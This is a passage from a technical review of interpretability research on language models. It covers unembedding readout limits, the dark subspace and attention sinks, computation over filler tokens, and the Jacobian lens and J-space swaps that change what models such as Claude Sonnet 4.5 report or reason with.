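where a is the right token and b is its strongest rival. The model writes a if M is positive. If h is the normalized final state and w_a is the unembedding row of the right token, then ℓ_a = π‖w_a‖, where π is the length of h's component along w_a. Ruscio and Thompson call π the answer's support. They raised it to T, its median value when the model answers correctly, by changing the state to

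h′ = h + (T − π) w_a/‖w_a‖.

Raising the right answer's support also changes the rival's logit, because rows are rarely perpendicular. For example, let w_a = (2, 0), w_b = (1.2, 1.6) and h = (1, 2). The logits are 2 and 4.4, so M = −2.4. Raising the support from 1 to 3 changes the state to (3, 2) and the logits to 6 and 6.8. The right answer's logit triples but is still lower than the rival's. Here, it becomes the higher of the two only when the support exceeds 4.

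In the eight models, the change put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random changes of the same size. Lowering the rival's support to a typical level worked in only 3% to 8%. In a further set of Qwen3 models, raising the right answer's support worked in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion. In nearly all the remaining failures, as in the example, the original rival was still ahead after the change.

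These high rates don't show that the models knew the answers, because the edit supplies the answer from outside by adding the right token's own direction to the state. Adding a wrong token's direction instead would presumably make that token win in many cases too. The edit also worked less well when the right answer was readable. Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, and the edit recovered the readable ones less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

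Their stronger evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, such as "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". They copied the last position's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, at the start of the last quarter of the layers. This recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. The model had produced the missing support in the successful run, and only the change of format kept it from doing so in the failing one. The test used only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but the 60 pairs for each Qwen3 model gave similar results.

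Readable right answers also seem to influence the output even when the model gives a wrong one. In the Qwen3 models, removing the right token's direction at the layer where it was most readable lowered the margin by 1.6 to 3.8 logits more than removing a random direction. The models were using the information, but not enough of it reached the final logits.

Common tokens have an advantage over rare ones. In 67% to 82% of failures, the final state averaged over all questions already favored the wrong token over the right one, and this average generally favored common tokens. But removing that advantage is not enough if the right token has too little support. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction most associated with token frequency, only 2% to 5% of the right tokens moved into first place.

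Even with the right first token in place, only 31% to 38% of the failed questions ended in a correct answer. The edit affects only one step, and the model produces the rest of the answer from unedited states. If the right answer is a person called Martin, the model may write "Martin" and then the surname of a different Martin. Some of the correct answers may come more from the hint than from the model's memory, since the first token of a name can be enough to guess the rest.

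These figures replace those of an earlier version of the paper, which normalized the final hidden state twice. For Qwen2.5-3B, the top token calculated from that state matched the model's actual top token in only 16% of test cases before the correction and 98% after it. The earlier version concluded that raising the answer's support almost never works in this model. In the new version, which also uses different prompts, it works for 91% of failures. In Qwen3 models, the family that Garcia mainly studied, double normalization reduced the match to between 0% and 34%. A similar mistake could explain Garcia's conflicting ranks for the correct digit.

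### When the answer format gets in the way

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short texts whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one about a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe found the answer that followed from the text for about 97% or more of 80 questions. The models' own answers were right for 35% to 53% of them.

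The probe used the same token position as the model's readout, so a difference in position can't explain the gap. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. It was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing had caused another, but 99% of the time when choosing between A and B, with each letter standing for one direction of cause and effect.

The probe result is less secure than its accuracy suggests. The study paired each question with one that reversed cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly overlap with the form of the question. They therefore built a better-controlled set, which distinguishes direct causes from mere correlations and shared causes. On this set, Qwen-14B's probe and the model's own answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them to explain.

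The interventions are also inconclusive. Shifting the state along the direction that separated the paired questions changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Of 42 wrong answers, 57% became correct when the whole state at layer 27 was replaced with one from a matching question that agreed with common sense. The control replacements corrected far fewer, but choosing yes or no at random would also correct about half.

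Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, isolated the effect of format more cleanly. Models saw 200 photographs and had to identify which of nine areas contained a named object. They always answered with a digit from 1 to 9, but the prompt described the nine options either in English, such as "top-left", or as coordinates, in pixels or on a scale from 0 to 999.

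| Model | English | Pixels | 0–999 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |

Chance accuracy is 11.1%. The two Qwen models score about the same with English names, but each far outscores the other with one kind of coordinates. According to their developers' reports, the older Qwen2.5-VL learned to give positions in pixels, and Qwen3-VL learned to give them on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The older model scores 5.0%, below chance, with 0–999 coordinates because it appears to treat them as pixels. In 53% of trials, it chose the option that would have been closest to the object if the coordinates were in pixels.

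To check whether Qwen3-VL-4B used the coordinates at all, Frontera Del Valle attached a wrong English name to each one. When the coordinates were in pixels, the model followed the name in 25% of trials and the coordinates in 16%. When they were on the 0–999 scale, it followed the name in 14% and the coordinates in 45%.

The model had difficulty matching what it saw to the descriptions in the prompt. The paper's title calls this a readout limit, but the unembedding used the same nine digit rows in every condition. Frontera Del Valle argues that the model can understand pixel coordinates in a question, since accuracy fell by only 3.5 points when the prompt gave a position and asked which of six objects was there. But the model may have answered many of these questions by checking which of the six appeared anywhere in the photo. It still scored 93.5% when the coordinates came with a wrong name.

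Larger models have less trouble with the format. A Gemini model scored 94.5% with English names and lost 11 points with pixels, counting only answers in a usable form. GPT-4o showed no significant loss.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. Frontera Del Valle found five cases in which a model scoring near chance had answered correctly. In one, the model wrote "Green" with a capital letter and a leading space, but the scoring program checked only for "green", which is a different token.

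### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Fit new output rows to the same final states | The new rows succeed, but no rule based on the old logits does | Nine new digit rows raise counting from 13.7% to 60.7% |
| Margin too small | Fit a better rule to the existing logits, or correct the model's average preferences | The right answer moves into first place | A better rule raises Qwen2-Audio from 70% to 90% |
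| Wrong position or time | Compare probes at several positions and layers, and let the model keep writing | A probe succeeds only away from the final state, or the right answer comes later | Counting rises from 22% at the first token to 91% after reasoning |
| Unfamiliar format | Describe the same options differently and keep the answer tokens the same | Accuracy changes with the description | English names raise Qwen3-VL-4B from 20.0% to 68.5% |

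The counting study made only one of the two comparisons needed to identify a wrong direction, because Garcia didn't fit a better rule to the original digit logits. Some of the 47 points gained might come from correcting a bias among the digits. The speech study made both comparisons, so it can separate the two causes.

Keeping the answer tokens the same matters because a new format can change several things at once. When Ding and Zhang replaced yes and no with A and B, they changed the question, the output rows that had to detect the answer, and any bias toward one of the words. Their result shows that the model could work out the answer, but not which of these changes helped. In the photograph study the digits stayed the same, so a change of output rows can't explain its result.

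If even a probe on the final state fails, the information may have been lost in earlier layers, or the model may never have had it. As Ruscio and Thompson did, copying in states from a successful run can show at which layers restoring the missing information is still enough to change the answer. Sometimes the model never had the information. When Garcia tried the probes on multi-step math word problems, they explained almost none of the variation in the answers. The model hadn't worked out the result by the end of the prompt, so no change to the readout could have produced it.

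## Can information the unembedding does not see steer behavior anyway?

Information that the unembedding would block can still steer behavior from an earlier layer, because later layers and attention can move it.

In the state (3, 1, 5) from the first section, the first coordinate is the logit of token a and the second is the logit of token b. If this is the state before the last layer, and that layer adds half of the third coordinate to the second, the final state is (3, 3.5, 5) and b overtakes a. Alternatively, an attention head at the next position might copy the third coordinate into the second coordinate there. The current token then stays the same, but the following one may change.

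### When does a change have no influence?

Let δ be a change to the hidden state at some layer and at position t. Let p_s(c, δ) be the model's next-token probabilities at position s when the text is c and a researcher has made this change. The change has no influence if

p_s(c, δ) = p_s(c, 0) for every position s ≥ t and every text c that can arise.

A change certainly meets this condition if, for any text, it leaves the final hidden state the same at position t and every later position.

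The condition is hard to verify. Measuring only the next token checks only s = t, and testing 500 prompts checks only those 500 texts. A change may have no effect in most texts because a later layer multiplies it by zero, like the gain that Darlington and Lisberger proposed for eye movements, but still matter in a text where the factor isn't zero. Finding one text in which the output changes proves influence, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, however many texts are tested.

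### Attention heads are narrow readouts too

Each layer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three matrices to get three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To decide how much position s takes from an earlier position j, the head computes the score

(W_Q h_s) · (W_K h_j).

A softmax turns the scores for the available positions into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values, W_V h_j, using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at position s.

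In LLaMA2 7B, the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, but each attention head's queries, keys and values have only 128. Each of the three matrices that compute them therefore has a null space of at least 3,968 dimensions, and information in that null space can't affect the matrix's output. So a head blocks most of the state, like the unembedding of a model with a tiny vocabulary, except that the head's output goes back into the model.

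Different heads ignore different directions. In each layer of LLaMA2 7B, the 32 heads read the state through matrices with 12,288 rows in total, and the feed-forward network reads it through another 22,016. The layer ignores a direction completely only if that direction is perpendicular to all 34,304 rows. Because the state has 4,096 dimensions, such a direction exists only if the rows span fewer than 4,096 dimensions after training.

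A direction's singular value in the unembedding does not indicate how strongly these other matrices respond to it. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, compared the components of three LLaMA2 models with the singular directions of the unembedding and found that the components vary greatly in what they can read and write. Some heads and feed-forward networks write mainly into the dark subspace, the 5% of directions to which the unembedding responds most weakly.

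### Why training keeps information for later tokens

Training adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its total error in predicting the next token at every position. The error at a later position depends, through attention, on the intermediate states at earlier positions, so training can shape those states to help predict tokens many steps later. This doesn't apply to the state after the final layer, because no later position can attend to it.

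*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a text that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit to illustrate what a model has to remember. Suppose a reader starts at an unknown point and sees two tokens.

| Tokens seen | Chance that the next token is 1 | If the next token is 0, the token after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50% | Always 0 |
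| 1, 0 | 50% | Always 1 |

After "0, 1", the next token must be the random bit. After "1, 0", the reader could be at either of two places in the pattern, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. Both contexts give the same next-token probabilities, so the unembedding doesn't need to distinguish them. But if the next token is 0, the token after it must be 0 in the first context and 1 in the second.

A reader's belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to where they might be in the pattern. Two pasts are interchangeable only if they imply the same probabilities for the whole future, which is the training counterpart of the condition for no influence. To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must distinguish pasts that aren't interchangeable, because it carries everything forward in one state. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and recompute the difference,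 so it was only a hypothesis that transformers also carry these distinctions forward.

Shai and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one kind of sequence, two random bits were followed by a third that was 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the hidden states, then measured the distances between the predicted belief states. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² of 0.95) and were only loosely related to differences in next-token probabilities (R² of 0.31).

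The regression recovered the belief states only when it used all layers together, and the final layer alone did not represent them well. In another process, where different belief states usually lead to different next-token predictions, the final layer did represent them. We would expect this if the last layers drop information needed only to predict later tokens.

The regression is a probe, so it shows that the beliefs can be decoded, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use them. Their sequences came from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. In real language, the number of possible beliefs would far exceed the number of dimensions in the model's hidden state, so the model could keep only a compressed version. They report one early follow-up in which recurrent networks trained on the same processes also represented the belief states.

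### The dark subspace as a place to park attention

Cancedda expected large models to do something similar and keep information about the whole text in the dark subspace, where it would interfere little with predicting the next token. Removing the dark part from the output of one early feed-forward network greatly increased LLaMA2 13B's prediction error, so the model was using it, but mainly for a different purpose.

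A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to bring in must still attend to something. Many heads attend to the marker that begins every text, which then acts as an attention sink. Suppose a head can attend to this marker and 20 words. If the marker scores 5 and every word scores 0, the marker gets 88% of the weight. If the marker's score drops to 0, the 20 words together get 95%, and the head adds a blend of all of them to the state.

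A good attention sink needs a state that strongly affects the heads' keys but adds little to the logits. In LLaMA2 13B, the feed-forward network of an early layer adds a very large vector to the state of the first token, almost all of it in the dark subspace. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it.

To check whether this explained the damage, Cancedda swapped the dark parts between texts at the same positions instead of removing them. The first token is the same in every text and can't attend to any other, so the swap changed every state except the sink. The large increase in error disappeared, but it came back when Cancedda removed the dark part from the first token alone. When Cancedda left the dark subspace intact and instead removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, chosen from the next weakest, error per token rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

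The attention sink shows that a direction the unembedding barely reads can steer behavior. The vector hardly affects the logits at its own position, but it changes what attention heads bring in at every later position. When Cancedda disabled it, the model often repeated itself, perhaps because its heads copied too much from earlier words.

Some ordinary tokens also received a lot of attention and had unusually large dark parts, mostly in directions other than the sink's. Cancedda could not determine whether they were additional sinks or had another function.

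### Copying and following a passage

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* studied the dark subspace at these other positions, always leaving the first token unchanged. In the first experiment, the model received 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Models normally reproduce the second half almost perfectly. The researchers swapped the dark parts of the states between different sequences, in four neighboring layers at a time, and rescaled each state to its original length.

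In Qwen3-8B, the dark swap reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%, nearly to zero, when it started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. As a control, the researchers swapped a band of directions from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum, wide enough to raise the error on Wikipedia text as much as the dark swap did. This left copying largely intact, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dark swap reduced accuracy less, but still by more than the control did.

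The second experiment used passages that contradict what the model learned in training. One names Gyanendra of Nepal, instead of Paul Hogan, as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. The researchers counted how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the answer from training. They also asked yes-or-no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. This time they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a single text, in layers 20 to 23.

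| Share of questions where the model preferred the expected answer | Unchanged | Dark parts shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage's answer, first dataset | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, passage's answer, second dataset | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, recall without a passage | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passage's answer, first dataset | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
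| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, passage's answer, second dataset | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recall without a passage | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The recall figures are averages over three sets of questions. In Qwen, the control damaged recall more than use of the passage, and the dark shuffle did the reverse. Shuffling far fewer than the dark subspace's 205 directions still produced the effect. On the first dataset, shuffling only the weakest 32 reduced Qwen's preference for the passage to 0.76, the weakest 64 to 0.63, and the weakest 128 to 0.37.

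The table's comparison between passages and recall is imperfect because shuffling positions can disrupt a long passage in many more ways than an eight-word question. After the shuffle, the model seems to have stopped using the passage and fallen back on any plausible answer. It did not switch to its memory, since the shuffle affected the probability of the remembered answer in almost the same way as that of an unrelated wrong answer.

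Another experiment changed the strength of the dark part without moving it. Strengthening it in layers 20 to 23 made both models follow the passage more often, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In Llama, the benefit peaked at a small increase in strength and then declined. The researchers later used the size of the dark part to detect answers that a passage doesn't support.

In the final layer, the dark directions make up 77% of the hidden state's length in Qwen and 58% in Llama, compared with about 22% for a random vector. They contribute 11% and 25% of the logit vector's length, so part of their effect could reach the output directly, without passing through an attention head. But a direct route would not explain why copying is impaired so much more than ordinary text prediction. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the dark directions influence where heads attend.

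These results are consistent with Cancedda's. In both studies, changing the dark parts of ordinary tokens had little effect on the average error in ordinary text. The large effects appeared when the model had to retrieve something from earlier in the text. Cancedda's guess about long-range information may therefore have been partly right, although the two studies used different models.

### How much of the state does the next token need?

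*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divides the state differently. For each prompt, Guda first removes the component along the unembedding row of the token the model is about to predict. Guda then splits what is left into the few directions in which it varies most across prompts, the few in which it varies next most, and the remainder, which covers thousands of dimensions, more than 99% of the total.

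Guda measured this geometry in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For questions with one-word answers, the ten instruction-tuned models varied mainly along about four directions in the first group and ten or eleven in the second. These numbers did not increase with hidden-state size, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates. Guda concludes that models have a narrow interface around the predicted token and that larger models add dimensions only outside it.

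The numbers may reflect the prompts more than the readout. The first group grew from about four directions to nearly 14 when story openings replaced one-word questions. The number of directions the remainder actively used, like the first group's, didn't grow with the size of the state, so this stability isn't specific to the supposed interface.

Guda then altered the remainder in the ten instruction-tuned models. Scrambling its direction in one early layer, while keeping its length, left only 6% of the generated texts unchanged. Most of the others were coherent but worded differently. Halving the remainder's length left 39% unchanged. In a later layer, Guda replaced the remainder with its value from one token earlier, and every text had changed by the second token.

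So the model depends on the remainder, but this is weak evidence about information that the unembedding blocks. The remainder is perpendicular to only one token's row, so it can still contain much of what raises or lowers the other tokens' logits. Changing it can directly give another token the highest logit.

Another experiment is more relevant to delayed effects. While the models continued story openings, Guda repeatedly rotated one group of directions at about 70% of the models' depth.

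| Directions rotated | Average number of tokens before the text changed | Texts that changed at the first token | Texts that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable (12) | 1.2 | 64% | 42% |
| Next most variable (16) | 5.6 | 28% | 9% |
| Most variable within the remainder (33 to 51) | 6.5 | 23% | 7% |

For example, Llama 8B received an unfinished sentence about consciousness and continued it. After a rotation of the first group, it instead commented that the question was incomplete. After a rotation of the second, it wrote the same first 25 tokens as it had without any rotation, then discussed the "hard problem" of consciousness. In all ten models, rotating the first group changed the output sooner than rotating the second.

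Guda takes this as evidence that models use separate directions for immediate and later output. A simpler explanation is that rotating less variable directions changes the state less. The models always wrote the most probable token, so a small disturbance would change the output only when two tokens were nearly tied. Guda compared the rotations with rotations of random directions, but not with disturbances that had an equal effect on the next-token probabilities. The arithmetic experiment by Juan and colleagues is better evidence of a direction reserved for later output, because their swap barely changed the current digit but affected the next one.

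Guda acknowledges that several findings depend on how the method divides the state. The ordering by variability follows from the definition, and the groups depend on which prompts the researcher compares. Guda also didn't test starting from another token's row or a random direction, so the results don't show that the predicted token has a special role in organizing the state. The importance of the remainder depends much less on these choices, because any method that sets aside about 20 directions leaves nearly all of the state in the rest.

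### Arithmetic over a row of dots

A model can also do useful computation at positions where its output is meaningless. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler, such as dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3, between a question and the word "Answer:". They tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

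With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" rose from 54% to about 72%. On chains of simple equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to recall two facts and add them, from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek and from 27% to 36% for Kimi. Filler placed before the question didn't help. A 2023 test of commercial models found no benefit from dots.

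A filler dot carries no information about the question, but it adds a position at which the model runs all its layers. Attention heads at the dots can read the question, and heads at the answer position can read the results from the dots. This allows more computation in parallel, but not more layers in sequence. The attention weights are consistent with this account. In one middle layer of DeepSeek, the answer position gave 16% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, it gave 3% to 4% to the question and 13% to 18% to the dots.

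Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate states, to decode numbers from the states at the dots. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the late layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

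To test whether the model used this content, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the keys and values at the dots in one question with those from the other. With 100 dots, this raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th among possible tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The rate was probably low because the answer position could still attend directly to the original question.

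The effect came mostly from specific dots. In questions with two facts, replacing the whole row of dots raised the other question's answer by 70 places. Replacing only the 12 dots where the first number was most readable produced 93% of that rise, while replacing the other 41 moved the answer by 12 places.

The logit lens decoded these numbers, so the unembedding can pass them and they were not hidden in the dark subspace. A Jacobian lens, which also accounts for the effect of later layers, decoded them at the same places. They didn't appear in the text because the researchers had already supplied the dots, so the model's predictions at those positions were not used. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, did so in 71% of attempts when instructed to, and on those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with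 25 counting numbers.

The lens would miss any part of the calculation that lies in directions the unembedding blocks. The transplants avoid this limitation because they copy everything that later heads can read from the dots. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate steps are single numbers or names, and concealing those steps offered the models no advantage.

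## Which internal representations can a model report and reason with?

The numbers at the filler dots affected DeepSeek's answers although the model never wrote them down. To find a general pattern behind such cases, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues searched for representations that a model can put into words when asked, then tested whether it also reasons with them (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They found that a small part of the hidden state strongly influences what the model reports and the reasoning it doesn't write out, while fluent writing depends mainly on the rest.

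### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate state, while the Jacobian lens (J-lens) first estimates what the remaining layers would do to that state.

If the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes by a small amount δ, the final state at the same position or a later one changes by about Kδ. Here K is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the intermediate state. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

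J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t.

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the usual normalization and unembedding:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each token's J-lens vector is its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ.

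The averaging separates a concept from its use in one text. Suppose a push along a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every text. In each text it also raises one other token by 2, such as "8" in a question about legs or "web" in a story about an attic. If that other token is different in each of 100 texts, the average effect is 1 for "spider" and only 0.02 for each of the others.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that averaging the slopes of a token's score across texts gives the slope of its average score. For small steps, and ignoring the rescaling in the final normalization, the token's J-lens vector is therefore the direction that raises its score fastest on average, though it need not be a good direction in any single text.

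Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v),

where a is the average size of the effect, ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. If a direction raises a token's logit by 5 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, ρ_c is 0 and the lens misses the direction, however strong its effect is each time. In four open models, the directions that the J-lens favored had steadier and more consistent effects on new text than random directions did.

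A third method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. On a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens showed only meaningless fragments before it showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model and rarely showed "Mars".

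Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. According to Nanda, a trained predictor learns everything that usually accompanies a state, including conclusions that the model computes only in later layers. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing.

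On six kinds of test prompts, the J-lens was the best of the three at finding a known intermediate concept but the worst at predicting the next token. Nanda notes that most of its measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on future tokens.

### What lies inside the J-space?

There are more J-lens vectors than coordinates in the hidden state, so they can reconstruct any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights and k usually 25 or less. The J-space part of a state is the nearest such sum, which they approximate with a step-by-step search.

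If the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays. The nearest point in the J-space to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). This remainder lies along another J-lens vector, so with k = 2 nothing would remain. Unlike a null space, the region outside the J-space can therefore contain information that affects the outputs of the lens and the unembedding.

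In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a typical position. They explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the hidden states than the same number of random vectors did. This held from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Before that range the lens showed mostly noise, and after it mostly the next token.

The 25 vectors usually represented far fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens ranked only about six of them highly at any point, and only one or two within a single layer. But after a single animal name, the lens listed several related words that the model had not read.

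### What can the model report?

The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. They then measured how much of the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" the state contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model answered "Rugby".

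This is unsurprising on its own, because the method picks out directions that make the model write a given word. It is more informative to test whether the rest of the model's representation of rugby can do the same. To do this, the researchers took the model's state just before its reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part contained a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

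Swapping the J-space parts brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. Even this smaller effect depended on the J-space. It fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens values at their original levels in every layer, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space.

They rescaled all these changes to the same size. At its natural size, the J-space part would be about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, since √0.065 ≈ 0.25. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has far more effect per unit of length, but it doesn't show how much each part normally contributes.

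A concept can also remain in the J-space until it is relevant to answering a question. In another test, the user told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the model's activations for that message, the model named lightning only at the right point in its reply.

A few attention heads largely carry the concept from the question to the answer. The researchers selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Disabling these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't lower it. In ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

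### Reasoning steps that stay unwritten

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer that matched the alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

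Planned words behaved similarly. Sonnet completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" at the start of the line changed the last two words from "coming fight" to "morning light".

To compare the J-space with the rest, the researchers computed a vector for each unwritten step without using the J-lens. They averaged states from prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for roughly 10–15% of their variance.

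| Part swapped | Naming a chosen item: new word in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder affected reasoning, but mostly because later layers turned its content into J-space content. Similarly, information that the unembedding would block at one layer can reach the output from another. The 6% may understate the remainder's own effect, because holding the J-space values fixed also keeps the original concept active there, which could counteract the swap.

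A successful swap doesn't show which part of the network does the reasoning. If an early component passes on "ant" and a later one looks up the number of legs, swapping in information about ants gives the answer 6. The result is the same if the early component looks up the number and the later one only forwards it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a swap that separates these cases.

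In one input, Jeff holds a football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. One module stores who holds what, and another stores where people are. The researchers copy the message about who holds what from the second input into the first, then ask where the football is. If the network answers "room", the receiving module ignored the message. "Kitchen" means it forwarded a finished answer, and "hospital" means it combined the message with its own information about where Bill is. Four small models built for the test combined the information in 97% of cases. Two other models differed only in their training data. One forwarded answers and the other combined information, but ordinary swaps and removals gave the same results for both.

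Two findings from Gurnee and colleagues count against simple forwarding in Claude. Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", worked in earlier layers than swapping answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. The same swap of France for China also changed a capital to Beijing, a language to Chinese and a continent to Asia, which no single forwarded answer could do.

That flexibility varied by subject. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none worked for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors of the number tokens.

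### Fluent writing takes another route

The same kind of swap can change what a model reports about its writing without changing the writing itself. Gurnee and colleagues tested eight passages, including a Spanish one in which they replaced "Spanish" with "French". In a second experiment, with eleven passages, they replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
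|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the Spanish text | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with matching line breaks | Breaks at about the right place | Breaks at the same place |

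"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the language tasks, but the model used it in only some of them. Information can therefore be in the J-space without affecting the task, much as a probe can decode information that a model does not use.

The swap covered only the question, so the model could still identify the language from the passage itself when continuing it. This weakens the evidence that continuation doesn't use the J-space at all, although the same swap was enough to change the reports.

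The counting experiment avoids that problem by swapping at every position, but there was little to swap while the model was continuing the text, since number tokens were almost absent from the lens. Their absence is informative because the model still broke its lines correctly. When a question required the count, it appeared in the lens, and swapping it changed the answers to match.

Other methods can reach the information behind fluent writing. Srivastav found a language direction in a Qwen model that switched running text from one language to another.

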